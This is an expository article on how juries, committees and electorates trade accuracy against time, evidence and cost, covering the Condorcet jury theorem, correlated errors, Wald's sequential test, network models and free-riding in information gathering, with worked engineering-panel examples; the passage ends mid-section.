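# Group Decisions under Limited Time, Communication and Computation

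## Accuracy, time and cost: the basic concepts

Juries, committees, boards and electorates usually decide better with more evidence, more members or more discussion, but each of these uses resources. Research on group decisions under limited resources deals with how much of each a group should use before it decides, and with what happens to its decisions when it has to settle for less. Economists, political scientists, statisticians, biologists and computer scientists have all worked on the problem, mostly for different kinds of group.

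A panel of three engineers must decide whether a pump is faulty. A correct decision is worth $1,000 to their firm and a wrong one is worth nothing. They can test the pump for as long as they like at $10 a minute, and each minute gives them another, not very reliable, reading of "faulty" or "sound". Ten more minutes cost $100, a tenth of the reward, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the panel's chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The firm could instead spend the money on two more engineers or another round of discussion, so it has to judge when more evidence, more members or more discussion is worth the cost. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study of a similar problem, with juries and political task forces as real-world examples.

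### What can run out

The panel uses several different resources. Ten minutes on the bench take ten minutes of clock time but thirty minutes of the three engineers' combined time. A group can also run out of evidence before it runs out of time, as when a court has already heard every available witness. Effort is separate from time too, because a member can attend the meeting without having read the file. A member who expects colleagues to read it may not bother, which economists call free-riding.

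Communication is limited when members hold different pieces of the evidence and cannot tell one another everything. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) credited Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner with a theory of teams in which members specialise because passing on information is costly. Computation is the least obvious resource. A chess player can see every relevant fact on the board but still cannot work out the best move, because there are too many continuations to follow.

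When a group should stop also depends on whether it faces a price or a budget, meaning a fixed amount that it may spend on the decision. At $10 a minute, the engineers save money by stopping early. If they instead have the bench for exactly an hour and no other use for it, they save nothing by stopping early and cannot continue past the hour.

### Two meanings of a good decision

When a decision has a correct option, accuracy is the probability that the group picks it. A panel deciding whether a pump is faulty faces this kind of decision, because the pump's condition doesn't depend on what the panel thinks. A town council choosing between two sites for a park may have no correct option to find, so it is natural to judge its choice by what the members want. A common test is whether a procedure that uses less time, communication or computation picks the option that a full vote would have picked.

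A shortcut can match the full group's decision and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a nine-member council would vote five to four for the riverside site, and a shortcut that polls only three members also picks the riverside. The shortcut matches the full vote, but if the question was which site stays dry in winter, and the riverside floods, its answer is wrong.

Real decisions often mix questions of fact with questions of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018), in *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, add that preferences between candidates rest partly on factual beliefs, which can be true or false. An accuracy figure is therefore hard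 to interpret without knowing what counts as a correct decision.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave what is now the standard argument for consulting more people. He considered a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent, so knowing that one member is wrong gives no hint about whether another is. Condorcet concluded that the group's accuracy rises with the (odd) number of members and approaches certainty.

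For n members, the accuracy is the sum of C(n,i) pⁱ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ over every number i of correct votes from (n+1)/2 to n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i members are right. With p = 0.6 and three members, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the group's accuracy is 0.648. Accuracy rises to 0.683 with five members and 0.710 with seven.

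The gains shrink because extra votes rarely change the result. Two new members can change it only if the existing members have split by a single vote. In a group of three, the new members correct a wrong majority with probability 0.288 × 0.36, or about 0.104, and overturn a right one with probability 0.432 × 0.16, or about 0.069. Going from three members to five therefore raises the group's accuracy by only 0.035. Adding just a fourth member would not improve accuracy if the group settles ties by tossing a coin.

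Condorcet's assumptions are demanding. One is that all voters are equally competent. If someone who is right 90% of the time joins two people who are each right 60% of the time, and the majority decides, the panel is right only 79.2% of the time, less often than its best member alone. The assumption that voters are right more than half the time also needs evidence. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that, without prior evidence of voters' competence, the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold unless the procedure gives more weight to better-informed votes.

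Independence is even harder to achieve. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, it doesn't remove shared causes of those votes. Jurors who heard the same lying witness tend to make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other.

### Charging for members

Suppose each member costs 0.015 of the reward, or $15 for the engineers' firm. Subtracting the total cost from the accuracy gives the net value of each group size, as a share of the reward.

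| Members | Accuracy | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.015 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.045 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.075 | 0.608 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.105 | 0.605 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.135 | 0.598 |

Five is the best size. Each extra pair costs 0.030, while going from three to five adds a benefit of 0.035 and going from five to seven adds only 0.028. However, any odd size from three to nine comes within 0.01 of the best, so a firm that picks a slightly wrong size loses little.

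The best size also depends on competence, first rising and then falling as members become more accurate. At the same price, the firm should hire only one member if members are right 55% of the time, seven if they are right 70% of the time, five at 80%, and three at 90%. An extra vote adds too little information to justify its price when members are barely better than chance, and there are few errors left to correct when they are almost always right.

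A fixed salary budget requires a different choice, between more members and more hours for each. In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) assume that competence starts at one half and grows steadily with study time. If it grows by ten percentage points an hour and the budget covers three hours, one person who studies for all three is right with probability 0.8. Three people who study for an hour each are individually right with probability 0.6, and their majority is right with probability 0.648, so the single expert is much more accurate.

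In this model, the trio does better than one person working alone only if its members learn more than twice as fast together. At double speed, each would reach 0.7 after an hour and the majority 0.784, still just short. This is a demanding condition, but groups whose members teach each other something could meet it. Arrhenius and Markström give the example of a railway engineer who can rule out bad bridge designs because a geologist is on the committee.

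### When members make the same mistakes

Error correlation is the degree to which members tend to be wrong on the same questions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. A simple formula gives that smaller number when every member's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The average of n such errors has (1+ρ(n−1))/n times the variance of a single error. The average of m independent errors has 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

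m = n/(1+ρ(n−1)).

This m is the effective number of votes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for survey samples whose members resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to records of right and wrong votes, using the average correlation over all pairs as ρ.

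With ρ = 0.25, three votes are equivalent to two independent ones, five to 2.5, nine to three, and ninety-nine to about 3.9. The equivalent number never reaches four, because the formula equals 1/(ρ + (1−ρ)/n), which stays below 1/ρ for any n. At $15 each, the tenth to the ninety-ninth members would cost the firm $1,350 and together add less than one effective vote.

This number does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, because the formula describes the averaging of errors and a majority vote is not an average (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). Hahn and colleagues repeat an older example that shows how much the two can differ. Members of a large group copy an opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise vote on their own judgement, which is right 60% of the time, as is the leader's. About 68% of the votes are correct when the leader is right, but only about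 48% when the leader is wrong, so the majority is right only when the leader is, 60% of the time.

Yet the correlation between two followers' errors is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which allows up to 25 effective votes, and 25 independent voters of the same competence would be right about 85% of the time. A low average correlation therefore gives little assurance that the majority is accurate when all of the correlation comes from one person. A theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992, and that Arrhenius and Markström restate, uses pairwise correlations to set a lower bound on majority accuracy, but in this example the bound is only about 51%. The opinion-leader model is still in use. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) starts from a version that allows unequal competence and more than two options.

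Voting fails worse when members are more often wrong than right, because the theorem then applies in reverse and adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right with probability 0.352 among three members, 0.317 among five and 0.290 among seven.

People who are usually competent can still be right less than half the time on some questions. Suppose half the questions a group faces are easy, and each member gets them right 80% of the time, while the other half are misleading, and each member gets them right 40% of the time. Each member is then right 60% of the time overall, as before. Majority accuracy rises from 0.600 for one member to 0.624 for three and 0.630 for five, then falls to 0.628 for seven. It approaches 0.500 as the group grows, because a very large group gets almost every easy question right and almost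 every misleading one wrong. Five is therefore the best size even if extra members cost nothing.

### Deciding when to stop

These calculations fix the number of votes in advance. Static sampling does the same with the amount of evidence. The engineers book twenty minutes on the bench and decide at the end. Under sequential sampling, they look at the readings as they come in and choose each minute whether to continue. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, the working-paper version of the study by Reshidi and colleagues, compares static sampling to classical hypothesis tests in statistics and sequential sampling to sequential tests.

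Sequential procedures need a running measure of the evidence. The usual one is the posterior, the probability assigned to a possibility after taking the evidence so far into account. If the engineers begin at even odds and each independent reading is right 60% of the time, the posterior for "faulty" is 0.69 when "faulty" leads by two readings and 0.77 when it leads by three. A stopping rule uses the posterior to determine when to decide, for example as soon as the posterior for either answer reaches 0.75. That level is called the stopping threshold, and finding the best one is a separate mathematical problem.

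Votes can follow a stopping rule too. If three members vote one after another and voting ends once two agree, the result is always the same as if all three had voted. When members are right 60% of the time, the group needs 2.48 votes on average instead of three. Many groups also have a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, or in some settings agree, before the group acts. A quorum protects against decisions by a handful of people, but it can also delay a decision that a handful could have made well.

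These calculations require knowing how competent the members are, how their errors are correlated and what resources each step takes, and finding this out takes resources too. Simon spent much of his career on this problem. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) observed that when information takes resources to gather, how much to gather becomes part of the decision. The version published in 1955 proposed replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have, an idea known as bounded rationality.

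Herbert Simon objected that adding search costs to the optimisation gives the decision-maker even more to calculate. He proposed satisficing instead, in which the decision-maker sets a level that counts as good enough, takes the first option that reaches it, and lowers the level if none does. A satisficing panel might run the pump until its members were 90% sure and then stop, without working out whether 90% was the right figure.

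## Mathematical models of when a group should stop gathering evidence

A group can calculate how sure it should be before it stops gathering evidence if it knows how reliable its evidence is, how much a correct decision is worth and how much it will lose by waiting. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in 1943. According to *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, the method was so useful in work on military and naval equipment that the authorities classified it as "Restricted" under the Espionage Act. It is simplest to apply when the group's members share one goal. They all gain equally from a correct decision and share the burden of reaching it, so nobody has a reason to free-ride.

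### Wald's sequential test

Wald's test keeps a running total of the evidence. In the earlier pump example, the engineers' readings are independent and each is right 60% of the time. A "faulty" reading is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the pump is faulty as if it is sound (0.6/0.4). The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.405, is the reading's log-likelihood ratio. Each "faulty" reading adds 0.405 to the total, and each "sound" reading subtracts the same amount.

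If the panel starts at even odds, the total is the logarithm of the current odds that the pump is faulty, so a total of L corresponds to a posterior of 1/(1+e⁻ᴸ). A lead of three readings makes the total 1.22, which gives the same posterior of 0.77 as before.

The panel sets one threshold above zero and one below, and keeps testing until the total reaches either one. Wald showed how to derive the thresholds from the error rates the panel will tolerate. If it accepts a probability a of missing a real fault and a probability b of a false alarm, the upper threshold is ln((1−a)/b) and the lower one is ln(a/(1−b)). With both probabilities at 10%, the thresholds are 2.20 and −2.20. The engineers' total moves in steps of 0.405, so they would stop when one answer led by six readings and had a posterior probability of 0.92.

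A panel that stops once one answer leads by three readings is right 77.1% of the time and needs 8.1 readings on average. A panel that fixes the number of readings in advance and goes with the majority needs 13 for the same accuracy. Waiting for a lead of six takes about 25 readings on average, compared with 47 for a fixed number with the same accuracy. No test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average than Wald's test.

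If a panel knows how much its time is worth but has no particular error rate in mind, it should keep taking readings as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the time they take. A few more readings can easily change the decision when the odds are near even, but almost never when the panel is nearly certain, so it should stop once its posterior probability is close enough to 0 or 1.

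The posterior at which the panel should stop taking readings stays the same throughout, provided that every reading costs the same and is equally reliable. The panel can't recover the money it has already spent, and its current posterior contains everything that the past readings reveal about the pump. A panel with a posterior of 0.77 after eight minutes therefore faces the same choice as one with a posterior of 0.77 after eighty.

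### A worked example with a drifting path

Many models replace separate readings with a continuous stream of very small ones. The evidence then forms a random path x that drifts upwards if one answer is true and downwards if the other is. The path follows dx = μ dt + σ dW, where μ is the drift, σ² is the variance added per unit of time, and W is random movement with no drift. Psychologists call this the drift-diffusion model. The log-likelihood ratio at any moment is 2μx/σ².

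*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* works through a case with a drift of 0.84 a minute in either direction and a variance of 1 a minute, the same values as in its laboratory experiment. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each minute of watching reduces the payoff by 0.2.

Suppose the panel must fix its observation time in advance. After t minutes it picks the answer that matches the sign of x and is right with probability Φ(0.84√t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The value of t that maximizes Φ(0.84√t) − 0.2t is 0.49 minutes, or about 30 seconds. Accuracy is then 0.72, the deduction for time is 0.10 and the net value is 0.62.

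Under a sequential rule, the panel stops when the log-odds reach some level G or −G. Its accuracy P is 1/(1+e⁻ᴳ). The log-odds drift towards the truth at 2 × 0.84², or about 1.4 a minute. When the panel stops they stand at G on the correct side with probability P and at G on the wrong side otherwise, which averages G(2P−1). The mean time is therefore G(2P−1)/1.4 minutes. Subtracting 0.2 times this from P and finding the maximum gives the condition

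2G + eᴳ − e⁻ᴳ = 1.4/0.2 = 7.

The solution is G = 1.46, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.81. The panel reaches it after 39 seconds on average, for a net value of 0.68.

| Rule | Mean time (seconds) | Accuracy | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for 30 seconds | 30 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Watch for 39 seconds | 39 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Watch for 66 seconds | 66 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
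| Stop at a posterior of 0.75 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Stop at a posterior of 0.81 | 39 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Stop at a posterior of 0.90 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The sequential rule is better than a fixed period, even though it takes longer, because it stops early on clear paths and uses the time on unclear ones. A fixed period lasts 30 seconds on every path. On some paths the answer is clear after ten seconds and the rest of the time is nearly wasted, while on others the evidence is still balanced at the end and the panel has to guess.

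The panel could use this advantage just to finish sooner. Stopping at 0.75 takes 24 seconds on average and is more accurate than watching for 30 seconds. But going on to 0.81 adds 0.06 to accuracy for an extra cost of 0.05, so the panel does slightly better by waiting. Going on to 0.90 would add another 0.09 but cost another 0.12. The best sequential rule is sometimes faster than the best fixed time. If waiting cost only 0.02 a minute, the best fixed time would be about four minutes, with an accuracy of 0.95, while the best sequential rule would average just under three minutes, with an accuracy of 0.98.

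If three people watch the same path and share the reward and the cost, each should still vote to stop at 0.81, whether the group needs two votes or three to end the process.

### Misjudged evidence and changing costs

The 0.81 threshold depends on knowing the drift. If the true drift is only 0.42 but the panel believes it is 0.84, the panel will treat every movement of the path as twice as informative as it is. It will stop after 43 seconds on average, believing it has an 81% chance of being right when the true figure is 67%. A panel that knew the true drift should stop at a posterior of just 0.61, after about 16 seconds, because such weak evidence is hardly worth waiting for.

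Panels that are unsure of the drift have a reason to lower their threshold as time passes. If the path is still near zero after several minutes, the evidence is probably weak, and more of it won't help much. The best threshold also falls as a deadline approaches. The constant threshold also assumes that errors are independent over time. If the engineers' gauge is badly calibrated, every reading contains the same error, and taking more readings won't remove it.

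### Pooling evidence in parallel

Three observers who watch three independent paths and pool what they see gather evidence three times as fast as one. In the worked example, the log-odds would drift at 4.2 a minute instead of 1.4. If the penalty for each minute stays at 0.2 regardless of group size, the best threshold rises to 0.94, and the group reaches it after about 34 seconds. The group is faster and more accurate than the single observer, who needed 39 seconds to reach 0.81.

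So the speed–accuracy trade-off is weaker for a group that can work in parallel. But the group uses much more labour, about 103 seconds of observers' time instead of 39. If the firm pays each observer 0.2 a minute, the best threshold goes back to 0.81. The three observers reach it in 13 seconds, faster than a single observer and for the same total cost of 0.13. At that wage, waiting to reach 0.94 would cost 0.34 and leave a net value below 0.60.

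The calculation also assumes that the paths are independent and that talking takes no time or effort. Three observers whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to only two independent observers under the formula for the effective number of votes, so they would gather evidence twice as fast as one person. Three observers watching the same path would gather evidence no faster than one.

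### Sharing evidence over a network

In a large organisation, most people exchange evidence with only a few others. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (Srivastava and Leonard, 2014) models a group whose members communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Each member keeps a running total of evidence, continually adding new evidence of their own and moving the total towards their neighbours' totals. Given enough time, every member's total behaves like the average of the whole group's evidence.

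With a high threshold η on this total, a member of the group takes about as long to decide as a lone observer with the same threshold, roughly η/β, where β is the drift. The error rate is much lower in the group, about exp(−2βnη/σ²) for a member of a group of n compared with exp(−2βη/σ²) for the lone observer.

A member's position in the network matters until the totals have settled. Members at the edge get the group's evidence late and through few contacts, so their totals contain extra noise, which can push a total over a threshold by chance. Srivastava and Leonard found that such a member decides roughly as if they had all the group's evidence but a lower threshold. In their nine-member example, with a drift of 0.1 and a threshold of 3, the formula they fitted to simulations lowers the threshold by about 0.5 for the most central member and 1.1 for the four outermost. The central member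 would then decide after about 25 units of time and be wrong about 1% of the time, while the outer members would decide after about 18 units and be wrong about 3% of the time.

An organisation that wants equally reliable answers from everyone should therefore set higher thresholds for members at the edge of the network. Srivastava and Leonard also calculate that central members reach any required error rate sooner. That result is less secure because it uses the members' full thresholds. The corrected thresholds used elsewhere in the same analysis would give all members with the same error rate the same decision time. Central members probably do have some advantage because they face less noise, but the approximation is too coarse to show how large it is.

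More connections help in some models but not in others. *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which members change their opinions after looking at those of their neighbours, and a group with fewer links is more accurate. The results differ because Srivastava and Leonard's members share evidence, which others can add to their own, while these members share only opinions, which don't show how much evidence is behind them.

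A group's network can also limit how long the group deliberates. Daniels and Romanczuk (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of network structure on speed and accuracy*, simulated networks of 200 members and 800 links in which members reinforce one another's leanings and slowly forget evidence. For a given decision time, the network's shape made little difference to accuracy. But the longest time the group could keep weighing weak evidence grew with the square root of the number of members who effectively took part. When a tightly connected core of ten members dominated, that number was small, so the group settled earlier and its best possible accuracy was lower.

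### The first to decide and the majority to decide

Members may report only their conclusions, which takes far less communication than sharing all their evidence. *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* (Dandach, Carli and Bullo, 2010) analyses groups whose members each run a private Wald test and send the result to a central counter. The group decides as soon as a set number of members have reported the same answer and more members have reported it than the other answer. The first member to finish decides for the group if that number is one, while a majority must report the same answer if it is more than half the group.

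Requiring more members to agree can never make the group faster on average. Under majority rule, accuracy follows Condorcet's formula. If each member is wrong 10% of the time, a group of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a group of five 0.9%. As the group grows, its decision time levels off at the point when each member has a 50% chance of having reached the correct answer. Raising the quorum above a simple majority reduces wrong decisions, but it also reduces correct ones because the group more often fails to decide.

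Under the first-to-decide rule, a large group decides at the earliest moment any member could decide. Its accuracy then depends only on which answer is more common at that moment, not on how good the members are overall.

Suppose each engineer calls the pump faulty when "faulty" leads by two readings, but calls it sound only when "sound" leads by three. When the pump is sound, an engineer working alone gets it right 64% of the time. Nobody can call it sound before the third reading, but each engineer has a 16% chance of seeing "faulty" on both of the first two. In a group of ten, there is therefore an 83% chance that at least one engineer has called it faulty by then. As the group grows, its chance of recognising a sound pump falls towards zero.

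The group does much better when all its members have equal thresholds. If every engineer waits for a lead of three, then after three readings 21.6% of a large group will have reached the right answer and 6.4% the wrong one. The counter compares the two numbers, so the group is almost certain to be right. This accuracy depends on many members reporting at the same step. When evidence arrives continuously, no two members finish at the same instant, and the first to finish decides for everyone. The group is then faster than a lone member but no more accurate.

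Dandach and colleagues also adjusted the members' private thresholds until the majority and first-to-decide rules gave the group the same error rate, and then compared the rules' speed. Majority voting lets each member be less careful, since the others can correct a mistake, but the group has to wait for more people to decide. For very low error rates, the majority rule was always faster. The first-to-decide rule was faster in groups of fewer than about five members at an error rate of 5%, and in groups of fewer than about nine at 10%. These cutoffs are for one kind of signal at one noise level, so they would differ for other groups.

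The members' evidence was also independent, and the first-to-decide rule works much worse when it isn't. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) studies observers who sometimes all receive the same observation and otherwise receive separate ones. No observer knows what the others have seen or decided. The first to decide is less accurate than someone working alone, and the accuracy of early and late deciders can differ by up to 20%. The effect is strongest when about half the observations are shared.

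This happens because the shared observations often push the first person over the threshold. Everyone else has seen them too, so anyone still undecided has probably had private evidence against that choice. The first decider doesn't know this and is just as confident as the last. Taking a majority among the early deciders helps only a little, because the same misleading observations influenced all of them. A group that knows the order of the decisions can do better by giving more weight to the later ones.

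### Watching others decide

In many groups, members see one another's decisions as they happen. *Decision Dynamics in Groups with Interacting Members* (Caginalp and Doiron, 2016) assumes that a decision shifts the evidence of a member who is still undecided by a fixed amount. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026) instead calculates how much a rational observer should update on another member's decision or continued hesitation. Its model builds on the one in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks* (2018).

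Each member's log-odds drift as private evidence comes in, and the member decides when they reach 1 or −1. Someone working alone would be right 73% of the time. The members all know the rules, so when one of them decides at 1, the others know that person's log-odds and add 1 to their own. Anyone already leaning the same way then crosses the threshold and follows at once, while anyone leaning the other way holds back. Those still undecided see who followed and who didn't, and update again.

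Bate and colleagues illustrate this with three members. Blue decides first, when Green's log-odds are 0.016 and Pink's are −0.135. Blue's decision adds 1 to each, so Green, now at 1.016, follows, while Pink, at 0.865, waits. Green's move shows that Green had been leaning toward Blue's choice, which adds another 0.361 to Pink's log-odds, bringing them to 1.226. Pink then follows too, making the decision unanimous even though Pink's private evidence pointed weakly the other way.

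Hesitation counts as evidence against the first decision. If slightly more members hold back than follow, the two effects partly cancel, and the undecided members return to gathering their own evidence. If the holdouts outnumber the followers by at least about six to eight, they all decide at once for the opposite answer. A large group can therefore often recover from a wrong first decision.

Watching others makes members decide much faster. The mean decision time falls from 0.47 units for someone alone to between 0.11 and 0.14 in a group of ten, and to about 0.07 in a group of a hundred. Members are also right more often, about 78% of the time in groups of seven to ten and 80% in groups of fifteen. Bate and colleagues cite a similar improvement in an experiment with people, who were right 74% of the time alone and 79% in groups of three to seventeen.

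The accuracy of the average member does not keep rising forever. In a very large group, somebody decides almost immediately. With probability p that person is right, and everyone else ends up following. With probability 1−p the first decision is wrong. The members who happen to be leaning the wrong way follow it at once, while the rest hold back, notice that they are in the majority, and choose correctly. A member's accuracy is therefore about

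p + (1−p)(½ + ε),

where ε is the extent to which members' private evidence favours the truth when the first decision arrives. The larger the group, the sooner that decision comes and the less evidence anyone has gathered, so ε shrinks towards zero. With p = 0.73, accuracy approaches about 0.87 in an infinite group. Since ε is always positive, large finite groups do slightly better than that, and accuracy must peak at some finite size.

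This peak occurs at a group size too large to matter for most committees. In the main simulations, accuracy passes the infinite-group level only at about 200 members. When the evidence is less noisy, so that a lone member is right 88% of the time, accuracy passes that level at about 20 members. The peak also concerns members who each act on their own decision, as animals do when they flee. If the group acts on the majority's choice, its accuracy keeps rising with size, because even after a wrong first decision, slightly more than half the members tend to hold back and choose correctly.

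Members who stay undecided are a bigger problem in small groups. In groups of three, 22% of members were still undecided after everyone had reacted to the first decision, and 45% of the groups had at least one such member. In larger groups, the next undecided member to decide was right only about 65% of the time. The undecided members have similar leanings because they held back for similar reasons, and the one with the strongest bias tends to decide next.

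The model assumes that members see every decision instantly, know exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is, and have independent evidence. It also assumes that they keep the same threshold in groups of every size. Bate and colleagues expect that the best threshold would change with group size if the model penalized delay and error. The peak in accuracy may therefore arise partly because members decide too hastily for the size of their group.

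In *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks* (2020), a group that mixes hasty and deliberate members decides faster and more accurately than one in which everyone has the same threshold. The hasty members decide first, at a higher risk of error, and the deliberate ones learn from how many of them agree. Here again, the group escapes part of the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy.

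All these benefits disappear if members notice when others decide but not when they hesitate. *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape* (2026) models animals deciding whether to flee from a possible predator. An animal that reacts to each departing neighbour but ignores those that stay is easily drawn into a false alarm, and these alarms spread further in larger groups. To keep the rate of false alarms steady, the animals must raise their thresholds in proportion to the logarithm of the number of neighbours they watch.

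## Mathematical models of committees whose members pay for their own information

When one committee member works to become better informed, the other members often share the benefit. For example, everyone gains from a better verdict when a juror concentrates through a dull day of testimony, but only that juror makes the effort. Because each member weighs the full effort of learning against only part of the benefit, a committee can be badly informed even when the information is well worth the effort overall.

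### The free-riding calculation

Suppose the firm gives each engineer on the pump panel a $100 bonus if the panel decides correctly. Each engineer has a different file of test records. An engineer who reads the file is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for one who guesses. Reading takes time that the engineer values at $4, or 0.04 of the bonus. The panel votes by majority, and nobody can tell who has read their file.

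On a panel of three, an engineer's vote matters only if the other two disagree. If both have read their files, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Reading raises the engineer's own chance of being right by 0.1, so it raises the panel's accuracy by 0.048. This gain is worth $4.80 to the engineer, more than the $4 cost of reading. All three therefore read, and the panel is right 64.8% of the time.

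On a panel of five, the engineer's vote matters only if the other four split two against two, which happens with probability 6 × 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.346. Reading therefore adds only about 0.035 to the panel's accuracy, or $3.46 to the engineer's expected bonus, and is no longer worth the effort. Each of the other four would also gain $3.46, for a total benefit of about $17, but the engineer who reads receives only a fifth of it.

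Even if the other four members all toss coins, the fifth member's vote decides the outcome with probability 0.375, so reading is never worth more than $3.75. Nobody on the panel reads, and it is right half the time. Adding two members therefore cuts accuracy from 64.8% to 50%, whereas Condorcet's formula predicts a rise to 68.3%. The five could recover most of the lost accuracy by agreeing that two of them will abstain.

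### Voting rules and committee size

*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) models a committee of identical members who each decide whether to gather information at a cost and then vote. Members gather less information than would be best for the group, and the committee's designer can respond by changing its size or voting rule. Requiring near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough. This holds whatever the members' preferences and the cost of information.

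Incentives help explain this. If a committee of five needs unanimity to make a change, a member's vote matters only when the other four all support the change. When the change is right, four members who are each 60% accurate all support it 13% of the time, compared with 66% for members who are each 90% accurate. Members of the less accurate committee have little reason to study a question that someone else's veto will probably settle.

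Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, gave the designer more freedom. Members buy information privately and report it, and the designer can choose any rule, including a random one, for turning the reports into a decision. They found that a rule that makes the best use of the reports can get every member to buy information only if the last member's information adds at least as much as it costs. The engineers fit this condition, since the third reader adds 0.048 to accuracy and the fifth adds 0.035.

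The designer can sometimes get more people to acquire information by making slightly less than the best use of it. Suppose a court can call one juror or two, and a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Jurors who listen to the testimony are right 80% of the time. Convicting an innocent person does 0.52 units of harm and acquitting a guilty one does 0.48, so the expected harm with one attentive juror is 0.1.

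If two jurors both listen, the court should acquit when they disagree, which reduces the expected harm to 0.0968. But if one juror says "guilty" without listening, the other decides the verdict, and the expected harm rises by only 0.0032. If listening costs a juror 0.05, neither has a reason to listen when the other does. If the court instead convicts with probability 0.31 when the jurors disagree, a juror who says "guilty" without listening can convict someone the other juror thinks is innocent. Listening is then worthwhile for both jurors, and the expected harm is 0.0988, still lower than with a single juror.

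Gerardi and Yariv showed that this technique has a limit. For any cost and accuracy of information, there is a committee size beyond which extra members don't improve the decision. The designer in their model ignores the members' costs, so the limit comes from free-riding rather than a wish to save effort. The limit would disappear if everyone could see who had bought information, because the designer could then deter free-riding by threatening to choose the opposite of what the reports supported if any member had failed to buy.

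Discussion before the vote makes the formal voting rule less important. *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2002) proved that when members can talk freely, all voting rules allow the same set of outcomes, except the two that require unanimity for one of the options. After talking, members can all vote for the option they settled on, and one dissenter cannot change the result unless that option requires unanimity. Persico's members cannot talk, so the voting rule matters much more in his model.

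### Large electorates in which each voter learns a little

The same logic seems to undermine elections. The political economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a voter who has almost no chance of changing the result "is motivated to shirk his share of the costs" of becoming informed. If every voter does this, the result may not reflect what they would want if they knew more.

Martinelli's model in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003) supports this argument's claim that each voter learns very little. The further claim, that the election is therefore no better than a coin toss, holds only under some conditions.

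Voters in this model choose how much to learn, whereas the engineers must read a whole file or none of it. A voter who chooses information of quality x picks the better option with probability ½ + x and pays C(x). In an electorate of N people, the probability that one vote decides a close election shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so voters choose a smaller x as N grows. The better option leads by about 2xN votes on average, and the random variation in that lead is about √N, so the electorate still becomes more accurate as it grows if x shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

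How fast x shrinks as the electorate grows depends on the cost of learning the first little bit. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to each voter. If the cost is x³, the first bit costs so little that x shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√N, and the electorate's chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows. With 101 voters, each is right 58.2% of the time and the election goes wrong 4.7% of the time. With 1,001 voters, those figures fall to 53.2% and 2.0%. If the cost is x², the drop in each voter's accuracy offsets the gain from having more voters, and the election goes wrong about 26% of the time in both electorates and in any larger one.

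Martinelli thus answers the pessimism about large electorates when paying a little attention takes almost no effort, which is plausible for people who come across political news anyway. If even the first bit of information takes noticeable effort or money, everyone in a large enough electorate stays ignorant and the result is a coin toss. The engineers' $4 is a cost of this kind.

The electorate may still do worse than a single well-motivated person. In both numerical examples, a voter who decided alone would learn enough to be certain. In the large electorates, the better option wins by a tiny margin, because voters keep learning only while the election is close enough for a vote to matter. The calculation also assumes that voters' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they all follow the same few news sources.

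### Consulting members one at a time

The five engineers who wouldn't read their files might read them if the firm changed how it asked them. Suppose a manager calls on them one by one in random order and stops as soon as three agree. The manager doesn't tell them how many colleagues have already reported or what they said.

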